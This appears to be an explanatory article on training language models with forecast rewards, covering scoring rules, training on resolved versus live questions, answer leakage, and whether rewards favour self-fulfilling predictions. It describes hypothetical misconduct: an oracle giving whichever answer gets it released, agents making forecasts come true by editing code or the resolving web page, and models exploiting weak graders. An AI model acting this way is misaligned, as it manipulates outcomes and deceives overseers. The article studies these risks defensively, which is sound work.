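# Training language models on forecasts of real events, and whether it rewards self-fulfilling predictions

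## Background: forecast rewards, oracles and self-fulfilling predictions

Forecast training is a way of improving a language model by having it predict real events. The model reads a question, such as whether a bill will pass by June, and states a probability. It later receives a numerical reward for accuracy, based on whether the bill passed. Developers borrowed the method from mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. Unlike the answer to a sum, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because people read it and act on it. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can therefore do well either by foreseeing the event or by helping to cause it. AI safety researchers raised this problem in the 2010s when they discussed oracles, hypothetical machines that answer questions. Economists had been debating the same problem with human forecasters since the 1920s.

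### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on this kind of training, distinguishes two sources of scores. A learned reward model, which developers train on human preferences, can score qualities that no program could check, such as whether a reply is helpful. When a program can check the answer, it provides the score instead, using almost no compute and giving the same result every time. Training on program-checked scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

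In each round, the training program draws a question, say 17 × 23, and the model attempts it several times. Each attempt, called a rollout, includes any searches and reasoning as well as the final answer. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the rollouts differ. A checking program compares each final answer with the correct answer. In the version that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make rollouts like the rewarded ones more likely.

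Many runs do this with a group-relative update, such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group. Suppose three of four rollouts give the correct answer, 391, and earn a reward of 1, while the fourth answers 381 and earns 0. The average reward is 0.75, so the update makes the three correct rollouts, at 0.25 above average, more likely and the wrong one, at 0.75 below, less likely. The algorithm has no information about why a rollout did well, so it reinforces whatever came before a high reward, whether or not the developers intended it.

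Rewarding a model for matching an answer key gives it no reason to influence the world. The product of 17 and 23 is 391 whatever the model writes. Similarly, a unit test runs the model's program on a known input and compares the result with the expected output, which nothing the model told a voter or a trader would change. The exception is interference with the check itself, such as exploiting a weak test, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the method's only failure mode.

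### Forecasting questions and how to score them

A forecasting question is about an event whose outcome the forecaster does not know, and it comes with rules for settling the answer. Resolution is when the answer becomes known and someone records it. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, produce many such questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the market Polymarket. They used an outcome reward, which a program computes from the forecast and what actually happened.

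Turtel and colleagues point out that ordinary RLVR tasks have deterministic answers that are available at once, whereas real events are noisy and slow to resolve. Because of the noise, a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, 70% may still have been the right probability. The delay also gives people time to react to a forecast before the event resolves.

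Their reward was the negative Brier loss. The Brier loss is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A common alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, where higher is better. The table shows how different stated probabilities score when the true chance of the event is 70%.

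| Reported probability | Brier loss if it happens | Brier loss if it does not | Expected Brier loss | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

A forecaster who says 100% scores 0.09 better than one who honestly says 70% in seven cases out of ten, but 0.51 worse in the other three, so saying 100% scores worse on average. In training, all the rollouts on a question face the same outcome, so a single update can easily reward the most confident rollout for being lucky. The reward favours 70% only when averaged over many questions.

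A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) trace an explicit statement of this condition to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules takes this for granted.

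A line of algebra makes it plain how much rests on the assumption. Write *q* for the true chance of the event. The expected Brier loss is then

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can reduce the first term to zero by reporting *q*. The second term measures how uncertain the event is, and it contributes 0.21 to every row of the table. A forecast can change this term only by changing *q*, and it lowers the term if it makes the outcome more certain.

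According to *What Broke & Why*, a reward leaves no gap to exploit when it measures exactly what developers want. A reward for forecast accuracy usually doesn't meet this condition. Developers do want accuracy, but they usually want it from a forecaster that tells them where the world is already heading, and a forecaster could also score well by influencing events to make them easier to predict.

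### Oracles

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The idea was that people could confine a highly capable and possibly dangerous AI, let it communicate only through its answers, and still benefit from what it knew. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pointed out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world, because people read its answers. They assumed the worst about its abilities and supposed that at least one possible answer would lead its keepers to release it. An oracle whose overriding goal was release would give that answer to any question. One of their remedies was the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only for predictions that nobody read.

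Self-fulfilling predictions can be a problem even if the oracle never escapes and isn't very clever. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, imagined a trusted oracle whose operators ask it about the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted either way. Since both predictions would be accurate, something other than accuracy must determine which one the oracle gives. They also worried that a system scored on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and that the most predictable worlds may be terrible ones. Bringing about such a world would take enormous influence, but the stock market example only requires people to act on the oracle's predictions.

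In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) argues that an oracle need not avoid affecting events, because people consult it to be informed, and information that doesn't change what they do is worth little to them. Heitzig sees the danger in how the system chooses when several answers would each come true if given. Any rule for choosing gives the system a way to influence events, and training could teach it to use that influence. This seems a better description of the problem than objecting to all influence, since people want a forecaster to issue a flood warning that gets a valley evacuated.

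### The bank that fails because people expect it to

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for an initially false belief that leads to behaviour which makes the belief true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictional bank in 1932, solvent and well run, whose depositors come to believe a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and the bank fails within two days. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit.

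A forecasting model could have the same effect as the rumour. Suppose it publishes the probability that a particular bank will fail within the next three months, and depositors and lenders read the forecast. A high probability frightens some of them into withdrawing their money. The bank sells assets in a hurry to pay them, perhaps at a loss, which makes failure more likely than it was before publication. A low probability keeps them calm. The effect is larger when the bank is weak and when people trust the forecaster.

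The published figure is a performative forecast, meaning that it changes the probability of the event it is about. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I apologize", which performs an apology rather than reporting one. A forecast can be performative without determining the outcome, for example if publishing it raises the bank's chance of failing by a few percentage points.

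Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a chapter in a handbook of sociology, proposes testing whether a prediction was self-fulfilling by asking whether the outcome would have been different had people believed something different. The forecaster helped to cause the bank's failure if a low figure would have saved it, but only foresaw the failure if the bank would have failed whatever anyone published. Biggs adds that the people involved typically see the belief borne out and wrongly assume that it was true from the start.

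An outcome reward also cannot distinguish a forecast that caused an event from one that merely anticipated it. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that the bank will fail, and it does. The Brier loss is 0.01 either way, because it is calculated only from the forecast and the outcome. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator needs evidence about what would have happened under a different forecast, which a list of past forecasts and their scores does not provide.

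### Forecasts that stay true after publication

The reaction function, written *f*(*p*), gives the probability that the event happens if the forecast *p* is made known. For Halley's comet it is flat, because the forecast doesn't affect the comet. For the bank it rises, because a higher forecast probability of failure makes failure more likely. It can also fall. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low predictions, so a low forecast raises the chance of graduation. The districts intend the forecast to undermine itself, but this can also happen by accident, as when a traffic app recommends an empty road and drivers fill it.

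A self-consistent forecast is a *p* for which *f*(*p*) = *p*, so it is still right after it is published and everyone reacts to it. Such a value is a fixed point of *f*.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so falsify itself. The forecaster could publish a figure corrected for the public's reaction, but the public would react to the correction too, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper that year, proved that a public prediction can be correct even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

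Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a pencil and a square. The bottom edge of the square represents the published forecast, from 0 to 1, and the height represents what then happens. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of *f* starts on the left edge, so on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, so on or below it. Anyone who draws the graph without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal at least once, and each point where they touch it gives a self-consistent forecast.

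The argument needs *f* to be continuous, with no jumps. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which it is not. The government imposes social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above one half. If it does, there are few cases, and otherwise there are many. So *f*(*p*) is 1 when *p* is at most one half and 0 when it is higher, and no published forecast matches the resulting probability. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in less contrived and otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

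The theorem also proves only that a fixed point exists. It does not guarantee that a forecaster who keeps correcting for the public's reaction will reach it, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, objected when the philosopher Roger Buck read it in roughly that way. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster in their model has to know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and doubts that real forecasters could. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, is more hopeful. He proved that an algorithm can learn forecasts that match outcomes on average, without knowing the reaction function in advance, by publishing many forecasts and observing what follows. Because it needs many forecasts, this method is more useful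 for a school system with thousands of pupils than for one large bank, which fails at most once.

Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be poor, because they can perfectly match the frequencies they bring about and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

More than one forecast can be self-fulfilling, because a rising reaction function can meet the diagonal several times. In an example of Heitzig's, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes the probability of success 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. Announcing 0.8 also makes it 0.8, but that equilibrium is unstable. The bank may also have both a reassuring forecast and an alarming one that would turn out right if published. Requiring the forecaster to be correct does not determine which one it should publish, even though the choice matters a great deal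 to depositors.

A proper scoring rule also won't reliably lead to any of the self-consistent forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that when a forecast can affect its outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster would believe about the outcome after making that report.

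This earlier work was about economists who make public forecasts, or hypothetical machines. By contrast, some language models in training answer questions about events that are already over, and many of their forecasts go only to a scoring program. Does an outcome reward still create an incentive for self-fulfilling predictions under those conditions? And do the safeguards that researchers devised for oracles suit the way developers now train and deploy language models?

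## Training on questions that have already resolved

Developers usually train forecasting models on events that are already over, which is called resolved-question training. This works because a language model's training data ends at a cutoff date and doesn't include the outcomes of later events. If the cutoff is before June, a developer working in December can ask the model about a June election, withhold any information from after May, and score the forecast immediately. The slower alternative, used in the training environment *FutureWorld* (2026), is to store forecasts on open questions and fill in the rewards after the events.

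Training on past events is fast, and the forecasts a model makes during training can't influence the events it is predicting. If a bank failed in March and the model was trained in November, nothing the model wrote during training could have caused the failure. How much this protects against rewarding self-fulfilling predictions depends on what the developer used as the correct answer and whose forecasts had already influenced that answer.

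### How a news story becomes a training reward

Finding a model's training cutoff can be hard. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have no official cutoff date. When asked for one, the models gave varying answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The researchers trained them on events up to April 2025, when Alibaba released the models, and tested them on events from May to August 2025, which were too late to be in Qwen3's original training data.

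Prediction markets supply ready-made questions with recorded outcomes, but fewer useful ones than their size suggests. The forecasting company Mantic counted about 848,000 numerical questions that resolved on three large sites in 2026. Removing duplicates left 304,000. Dropping sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices left 6,600, and dropping trivial questions, such as how many views a video would get, left about 3,900. These counts come from *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), a post on the website of Thinking Machines, the AI company whose training service Mantic used.

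Developers therefore also use language models to write questions from the news. In Chandak and colleagues' pipeline, one model drafts up to three questions from each article, each with background, rules for settling it and an answer copied from the article. A second model discards questions that the article doesn't clearly answer, keeps the best of the rest and rewrites any wording that gives the answer away. A typical question is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date in July. The pipeline produced about 745,000 drafts from 248,321 articles and kept 52,183 of them.

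The model needs evidence from before the forecast date and none from after it. The simplest method is to collect the evidence in advance. Turtel and colleagues picked a random date while each Polymarket question was open and put earlier news headlines into the prompt. In more recent runs, the model does its own research during the rollout, using search tools that return only material from before the forecast date. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an environment of this kind from 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. A model can forecast the same event from several past dates. Mantic keeps its own copy of Wikipedia's entire revision history, among other sources, because outside services limit how often a program may call them. Its latest run would have taken about nine years within those limits.

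Finally, a program scores each forecast against the recorded outcome, and a group-relative update makes the higher-scoring rollouts more likely. GRPO usually divides by the spread of the group's rewards, but most developers leave this step out because it can distort the scoring rule. Turtel and colleagues also showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcomes.

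Most of these runs use the Brier loss or the log score as the reward. Chandak and colleagues had to adapt the Brier score because their model answers with a name and a probability *q* that the name is right. Their version gives 1 − (*q* − 1)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the answer has a true chance *c* of being right, the model maximizes its expected score by reporting *q* = *c*, which gives *c*². For an answer with a 5% chance, this is 0.0025, barely more than the 0 that the model can get by naming anyone and reporting *q* = 0.

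This reward alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions, which isn't surprising given how little it could gain from a good long shot. Rewarding accuracy alone damaged calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predictions come true. The combined reward is the sum of the two. If a right answer earns one extra point, the 5% guess is worth 0.0525, and the model still does best by stating *q* honestly because the extra point doesn't depend on *q*.

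### What the training achieved

Early training runs taught models to estimate a probability from a fixed set of evidence. Turtel and colleagues got their best result by adding 100,000 questions generated from news to their 10,000 from Polymarket and combining seven forecasts per question. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B with the log score as its reward. Training cut the model's Brier loss on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus by 27%, and the model overtook a Qwen3 model seven times its size. Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that became competitive with much larger commercial models.

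Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and measured it by the Metaculus baseline score, which is 0 for a forecaster who always says 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, reports that training raised the model's score by 7 points, to slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Other AI agents had researched every question beforehand, and the model had a tool for building probability distributions. Without the research and the tool, it gained only 3 points.

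Because the evidence made so much difference, developers also began training models to do the research. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a Qwen model make up to three web searches per question. During training, it came to search less and submit a forecast more reliably. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained GLM-4.5-Air in the Forecast-Dojo environment, using several forecast dates per event. They then swapped the evidence that the trained and untrained models had collected, and showed that training had made the model better at both finding and judging evidence.

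In its November 2026 run, Mantic trained Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, with a pool of 45,000 generated questions. On 200 numerical questions it had not trained on, the trained model was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, for a fifteenth of the cost. In another run, a developer let the much larger DeepSeek V3.1 search archived web pages and old versions of Wikipedia. Its accuracy on 100 Metaculus questions was still improving at the last checkpoint.

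The table shows scores before and after training for five of these runs. The test questions differ from row to row, so comparing rows gives little evidence about which method is best.

| Model | Training questions | Reward | Test measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | Negative Brier loss | Brier loss, Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 |
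| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | Log score | Brier loss, Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | Brier | Baseline score, Metaculus (higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 from Polymarket | 1 minus Brier loss | Calibration error, Polymarket | 0.185 | 0.128 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events from Polymarket | Negative Brier loss | Brier loss over all options, Forecast-Dojo | 0.731 | 0.626 |

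The last row looks worse because many of its events have several possible outcomes, and the measure adds the squared errors for every outcome. A forecast that spread the probability evenly over the options would score 0.771.

All five models improved on their starting points, but the crowd was still more accurate wherever the developers compared the two. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 on the questions where the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.190 (lower is better). Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their small model finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier loss of 0.254 against 0.256. Answering 50% to every question would have beaten both, with a score of 0.25. These were hard questions on which market prices left the outcome uncertain, but those prices still scored 0.189.

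### Why no rollout can change its own answer

In November, a model attempts the question about the bank that failed in March. It sees only news from before February, and its four rollouts give probabilities of failure of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The Brier losses are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.075. The update makes the last two rollouts more likely because their losses are below the average, and makes the first two less likely.

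Suppose the rollout that predicted 90% also contained a warning that would have led depositors to rush to withdraw their money if they had read it in February. Its loss would still be 0.01, the same as without the warning. If the bank had survived, the loss would have been 0.81 with or without the warning. Training gives no direct credit for influence, because the outcome was already settled when the model wrote the rollout.

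The same point follows from the expected Brier loss, (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is now the chance of the event given the evidence. Influence could otherwise reduce the second term, but here it is the same for every rollout on the question. Subtracting the group's average removes it, so expected differences in reward between rollouts come only from the first term. The reaction function is flat during training because the events have already happened, which also satisfies McCarthy's 1956 condition for proper scoring rules, that the forecaster can't influence the event. This holds even for a capable or badly behaved model, since skill at manipulating events would earn it no extra reward.

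The papers mostly treat this independence as part of the set-up. *Future-as-Label* describes outcomes as "independent of the model". A separate language model, which never sees the forecasts and does not change during training, reads later news and records what happened. Its mistakes add noise to the reward, but the forecaster has no way to cause them. In *ALPHABET*, the proof about the training update assumes that the forecasts are independent of the outcome given the evidence. That assumption is safe for past events, but it would need another justification if people read the forecasts before the event.

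A reward that gives no credit for influence doesn't penalize it either. If the alarming warning happens to appear in rollouts that forecast well, the update reinforces it along with everything else in them. The argument also doesn't establish what the model will do once people read its forecasts, so developers have to test that separately.

Using resolved questions also keeps the model from influencing only the event, not the scoring, and some scoring programs judge text as well as numbers. In the runs of Chandak and colleagues, a small language model decides whether the forecaster's answer matches the true one, since "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" should both count. In their manual checks, it was right at least 95% of the time. Turtel and colleagues used a scorer that adds reward for a good explanation and deducts it for gibberish. A model could learn to exploit either grader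 without affecting any event, which is the ordinary problem with weak graders.

### When the answer leaks to the forecaster

Training on past events carries a different risk, which is that the model may find out what happened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, requesting only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one returned page contained a major clue from after that date, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

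They then gave gpt-oss-120b some of the pages from Google and asked it to forecast 93 of the questions. With clean pages, its Brier loss was 0.24, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. With pages that contained strong clues or the answer, the loss was roughly 0.11. A developer who didn't know about the leaks would mistake the lower loss for a large improvement in forecasting.

Some of the leaks are easy to miss. A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, contained launches up to 2023 because its owners kept updating it. A box of related stories beside a 2016 article mentioned a launch in December 2023. One page mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, even though it gave its last update as 2020. The absence of an event can also reveal an answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which indicated that there had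 not been one by 2024. The ranking of search results can also reflect later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7", restricted to pages from before 2022, that returned prominent articles about conflict in the Middle East.

The choice of questions can also leak information. If a developer takes questions about whether something will happen by the end of next year and keeps only those that have already resolved, most will have resolved early because the event happened. Turtel and colleagues dealt with this in their test set by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

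In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish leaks through the evidence from leaks through the text that the model originally learned from. Search filters cannot stop the second kind. The cutoff of the Qwen3 models is uncertain, and Chandak and colleagues included training events from as early as January 2024, so the models may have already known some of the answers.

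To keep answers from leaking through the evidence, the researchers used fixed monthly snapshots of news instead of search engines. As a further precaution, they supplied no article from the last month before a question resolved. They also found that leaks can harm training as well as inflate the results. When they skipped the step that removes answers from the wording of the questions, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for giveaways.

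Afifi and colleagues kept live web search but filtered it in three ways. A blocklist excludes prediction-market sites, a program removes results and lines with late dates, and a language model checks what remains. Filtering this strict can leave the model with outdated information. In one published rollout, the model had to predict on 11 June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected both pages it tried to open, so it relied on an article from August 2024 and considered what Trump would do if elected. It gave a probability of 20%, and it received a high reward because the meeting did not happen.

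Leaks are a serious fault in a training run, but they don't make a forecast performative. A performative forecast influences the event, whereas a leak gives the model information about how the event turned out. Rewarding a model for finding leaked answers teaches it to look for them, without rewarding it for influencing events. An evaluator can expose a leak by repeating the forecasts with snapshots saved before the event, but this test would not reveal a performative effect.

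### Market prices as targets

Because single outcomes are noisy, some developers train on other targets instead of the outcome or alongside it. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) measured the effect of this noise using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy trained one copy of a small model on the true answers. For a second copy, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with 100 or 0 by a weighted coin flip, just as an event with a 70% chance either happens or doesn't. Levy rewarded a third copy only for using the right format. After training, the first copy solved about 75% of the problems, the second about 65% and the third about 67%, so at this scale training on the noisy answers was worse than training with no information about them.

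When Levy trained models on real resolved questions, they ended up answering 50% to every question. Other teams' results show that this can be avoided. In a note from October 2026, Levy accepts that dividing rewards by the group's spread weakened these runs. Levy got much better results in the thesis by using the current Polymarket price as the target, on the 512 markets with the most trading. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to the market price than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was.

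With prices as targets, the timing of the events no longer protects against self-fulfilling forecasts. Many of the events were still open, so a forecast could in principle have affected them, but it could not have affected the reward because Levy had stored the prices before training began. That protection would disappear if a developer published the forecast first and looked up the price afterwards. A model could then score well by persuading traders, which is much easier than causing a bank to fail.

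A stored price still reflects traders' forecasts. Traders read polls, news and, increasingly, the output of AI models, and their prices can affect events. If a 60% market price for the bank's failure is frightening depositors, the price already includes traders' estimate of how that fear will affect the bank. A model trained to match the price learns to predict the market together with the market's effects on the world. Training doesn't reward the model for adding to those effects, but the price also doesn't isolate what the bank's finances would have led to without the market's influence.

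A model can also match the crowd's forecast instead of making its own. Afifi and colleagues hid the market price during training because all the models that saw it moved their forecasts towards it, and none reliably beat it.

Mantic's November run combines both sources of reward by mixing the log score for the actual outcome with the log score the forecast would be expected to get if an ensemble of leading models had the probabilities right. The second part doesn't depend on how the event happened to turn out, but it pulls the model's forecasts towards the ensemble's, so the model will inherit some of the ensemble's mistakes. If the two parts had equal weight, the true probability were 70% and the ensemble's forecast were 60%, the model would maximise its expected reward by forecasting 65%. The rollouts can't influence the ensemble part of the reward either, as long as the ensemble makes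 its forecast without seeing them.

### Bets that nobody placed

Developers sometimes use simulated trades to show that a model's forecasts contain information missing from market prices. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share in each of 1,265 Polymarket questions, betting on the event if their trained model's forecast was above the market price and against it if the forecast was below. The bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52. Almost all of the profit came from the most uncertain questions, those with market prices between 40% and 60%.

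The simulation prices each share at the last quoted price plus one cent for fees and slippage, the extra cost of trading at a worse price than the one quoted. After that cent, the profit is about four cents a share. Buying thousands of shares would push the price up and reduce that profit, and the paper warns against reading the result as an estimate of real trading profits.

Price impact also matters for self-fulfilling predictions, because a large bet with real money moves the odds that everyone else sees. Simulated bets have no such effect, so a trading model that showed no problems in simulation could considerably affect the market, and through the market the event, the first time it trades with real money.

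### Answers that depend on earlier advice

The developer who trained DeepSeek V3.1 also included questions about personal decisions, such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" People often ask language models for this kind of advice, which makes the questions attractive, but they are harder to classify than questions about elections. A question resolves only if the person does X, so people who were talked out of it drop out of the data. A forecast can also affect whether someone feels regret. Someone who took a job after reading that there was an 80% chance of regretting it may see the first bad week as evidence that the forecast was right.

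Such a question is as safe as the bank example if the person decided, lived with the decision and reported the result before the training run, without having seen any forecast. If an earlier forecast influenced the person, the answer reflects that influence, although the new rollouts still can't change it. If a language model stands in for the person and reads the rollout before saying how it feels, the rollout can directly affect its own reward, and the question shouldn't count as resolved. For each question, a developer needs to know who supplied the answer, when, and what they had read beforehand.

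The same check applies to the model's own predecessors. Suppose a company's first forecasting model publishes an 80% chance that the bank will fail, depositors panic, and it fails. A year later the company trains a second model on that question, with news reports of the first forecast among the evidence. A high probability is the right answer, and no rollout of the second model caused the failure, but the update reinforces agreement with a forecast that came true partly because the company published it. If the company also keeps whichever model has the best public record, it favours models whose forecasts help cause the outcomes they predict, even though every training question was about the past.

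*Future-as-Label* leaves feedback after deployment for later work, and Xu and colleagues list feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the field's open problems. A company can at least record every forecast it publishes and leave those questions out of the next training set.

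## Training on questions that are still open

In live training, the model forecasts an event before it happens, and the developer assigns the reward once the outcome is known. Search results cannot leak an answer that does not exist yet, which avoids a persistent problem with training on past questions. Unlike a forecast about a past event, however, a live forecast can in principle affect the outcome that determines its reward.

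### How FutureWorld trains a model overnight

*FutureWorld*, released in April 2026, is an open environment in which AI agents learn directly from the outcomes of their own forecasts. Its developers believe it is the first of its kind. Each day it collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on April 18. A language model removes questions that are unimportant, unsafe to release or impossible to settle with public evidence. This leaves about 2,000 questions on a typical day, and a program picks 500 of them, balancing the subjects and avoiding near-duplicates.

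At 20:00 the model receives the 500 questions, all due to resolve the next day. It produces four rollouts per question, and in each one it must search the web at least once before giving a probability. FutureWorld stores the complete rollouts. At 20:30 the following day, it retrieves the answers with programs written for each source. The reward for each rollout is its negative Brier loss. A rollout that didn't end in a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible score. FutureWorld then applies a group-relative update to the model.

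Many answers don't arrive in time. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at 20:30, because a website was slow to publish the result or the event had been postponed or cancelled. FutureWorld discards these questions, which leaves roughly 320 questions and 1,300 rollouts a day. Discarding them wastes computation and may also skew what the model learns, since events that run late are more likely to be excluded.

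The developers trained three small open models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days each and saved a copy after every day. All nine versions of each model, including the untrained one, then forecast the same 500 questions on the same day, so later versions could not score better just because they got easier questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while the Brier loss and the calibration error fell. The paper plots these gains but doesn't give the numbers. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones on a separate test with multiple-choice and numerical questions, which the training had not used, and in some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

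So even small models trained on two graphics processors can learn despite a day's delay. The experiment did not compare them with the same models trained on a similar number of resolved questions, so it does not show whether live training is worth the extra trouble.

### Who reads a forecast while it waits

The FutureWorld paper doesn't describe anyone reading the stored forecasts before the questions resolve. The forecasts stay in the training system for about a day, and during that time the model sends out only search queries. If this description is complete, the forecasts don't affect the outcomes (the reaction function is flat), and the reward gives no more credit for influence than it would on past questions.

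This protection is weaker than the one past questions provide, because it depends entirely on how the developers handle the forecasts. The paper doesn't present it as a safeguard. A colleague could put the forecasts on a public dashboard without changing the training code.

An open question therefore creates an incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts only if the forecast, or something else the model does during the rollout, can affect the answer before the program computes the reward. The table lists six routes by which this could happen, for a developer to check before a live run and again whenever someone changes what the model can do or who sees its output.

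| Route | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Depositors read that a bank will probably fail and withdraw their money | Who can see the forecast before resolution? |
| Trading | A fund buys shares on the strength of a forecast that a merger will go through, and the rising price reassures the merger's lenders | Does any person or program place orders based on the forecast? |
| Advice to the person who decides | A minister asks whether a bill will pass, hears 15% and withdraws it | Does the person asking control the outcome? |
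| The agent's own actions | An agent forecasts whether a team will release its software by Friday, and can also edit the code | What can the agent's tools change? |
| The source that settles the question | An agent forecasts a figure on a public web page that it can edit | Who can alter the record, and can the model reach them? |
| Market prices | Monday's forecast raises a market price, and Tuesday's model reads the price as fresh evidence | Does the model read markets that its own forecasts can move? |

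Advice is easy to overlook because it never becomes public. A forecast that one minister reads in private may affect a bill more than one that a hundred thousand people read online, so a developer who measures influence by audience size will miss the effect of advice.

An agent can also make its forecast come true through its own actions, and keeping the forecast secret does not prevent this. If it can edit the code, for example, it can delay the release itself. FutureWorld's agents can only search, which is about as safe as a tool can be. Other forecasting agents have more freedom. Xu and colleagues warn that broad permissions can turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary order or alert, and that the possible consequences grow with every added tool.

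Market prices can create a feedback loop that is harder to detect from within a single training run. FutureWorld lets its agents read Polymarket and similar sites, and leaves the effect on their behaviour for later work. Reading a price gives the model no influence by itself, but a loop forms if the developer also publishes the model's forecasts and traders act on them. The next day's model then reads a price that already reflects the previous day's forecast and treats it as the crowd's independent opinion. The model can become more and more confident without new evidence. The loop also affects the reward only if the price influences the event or the developer uses a later price as the target.

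### What bettors have done to outcomes

Prediction markets provide the best evidence that some of these routes work in practice. Bettors, like models in training, are rewarded when the recorded answer matches their forecast. But bettors also have money, colleagues and the ability to act physically, which most models in training lack.

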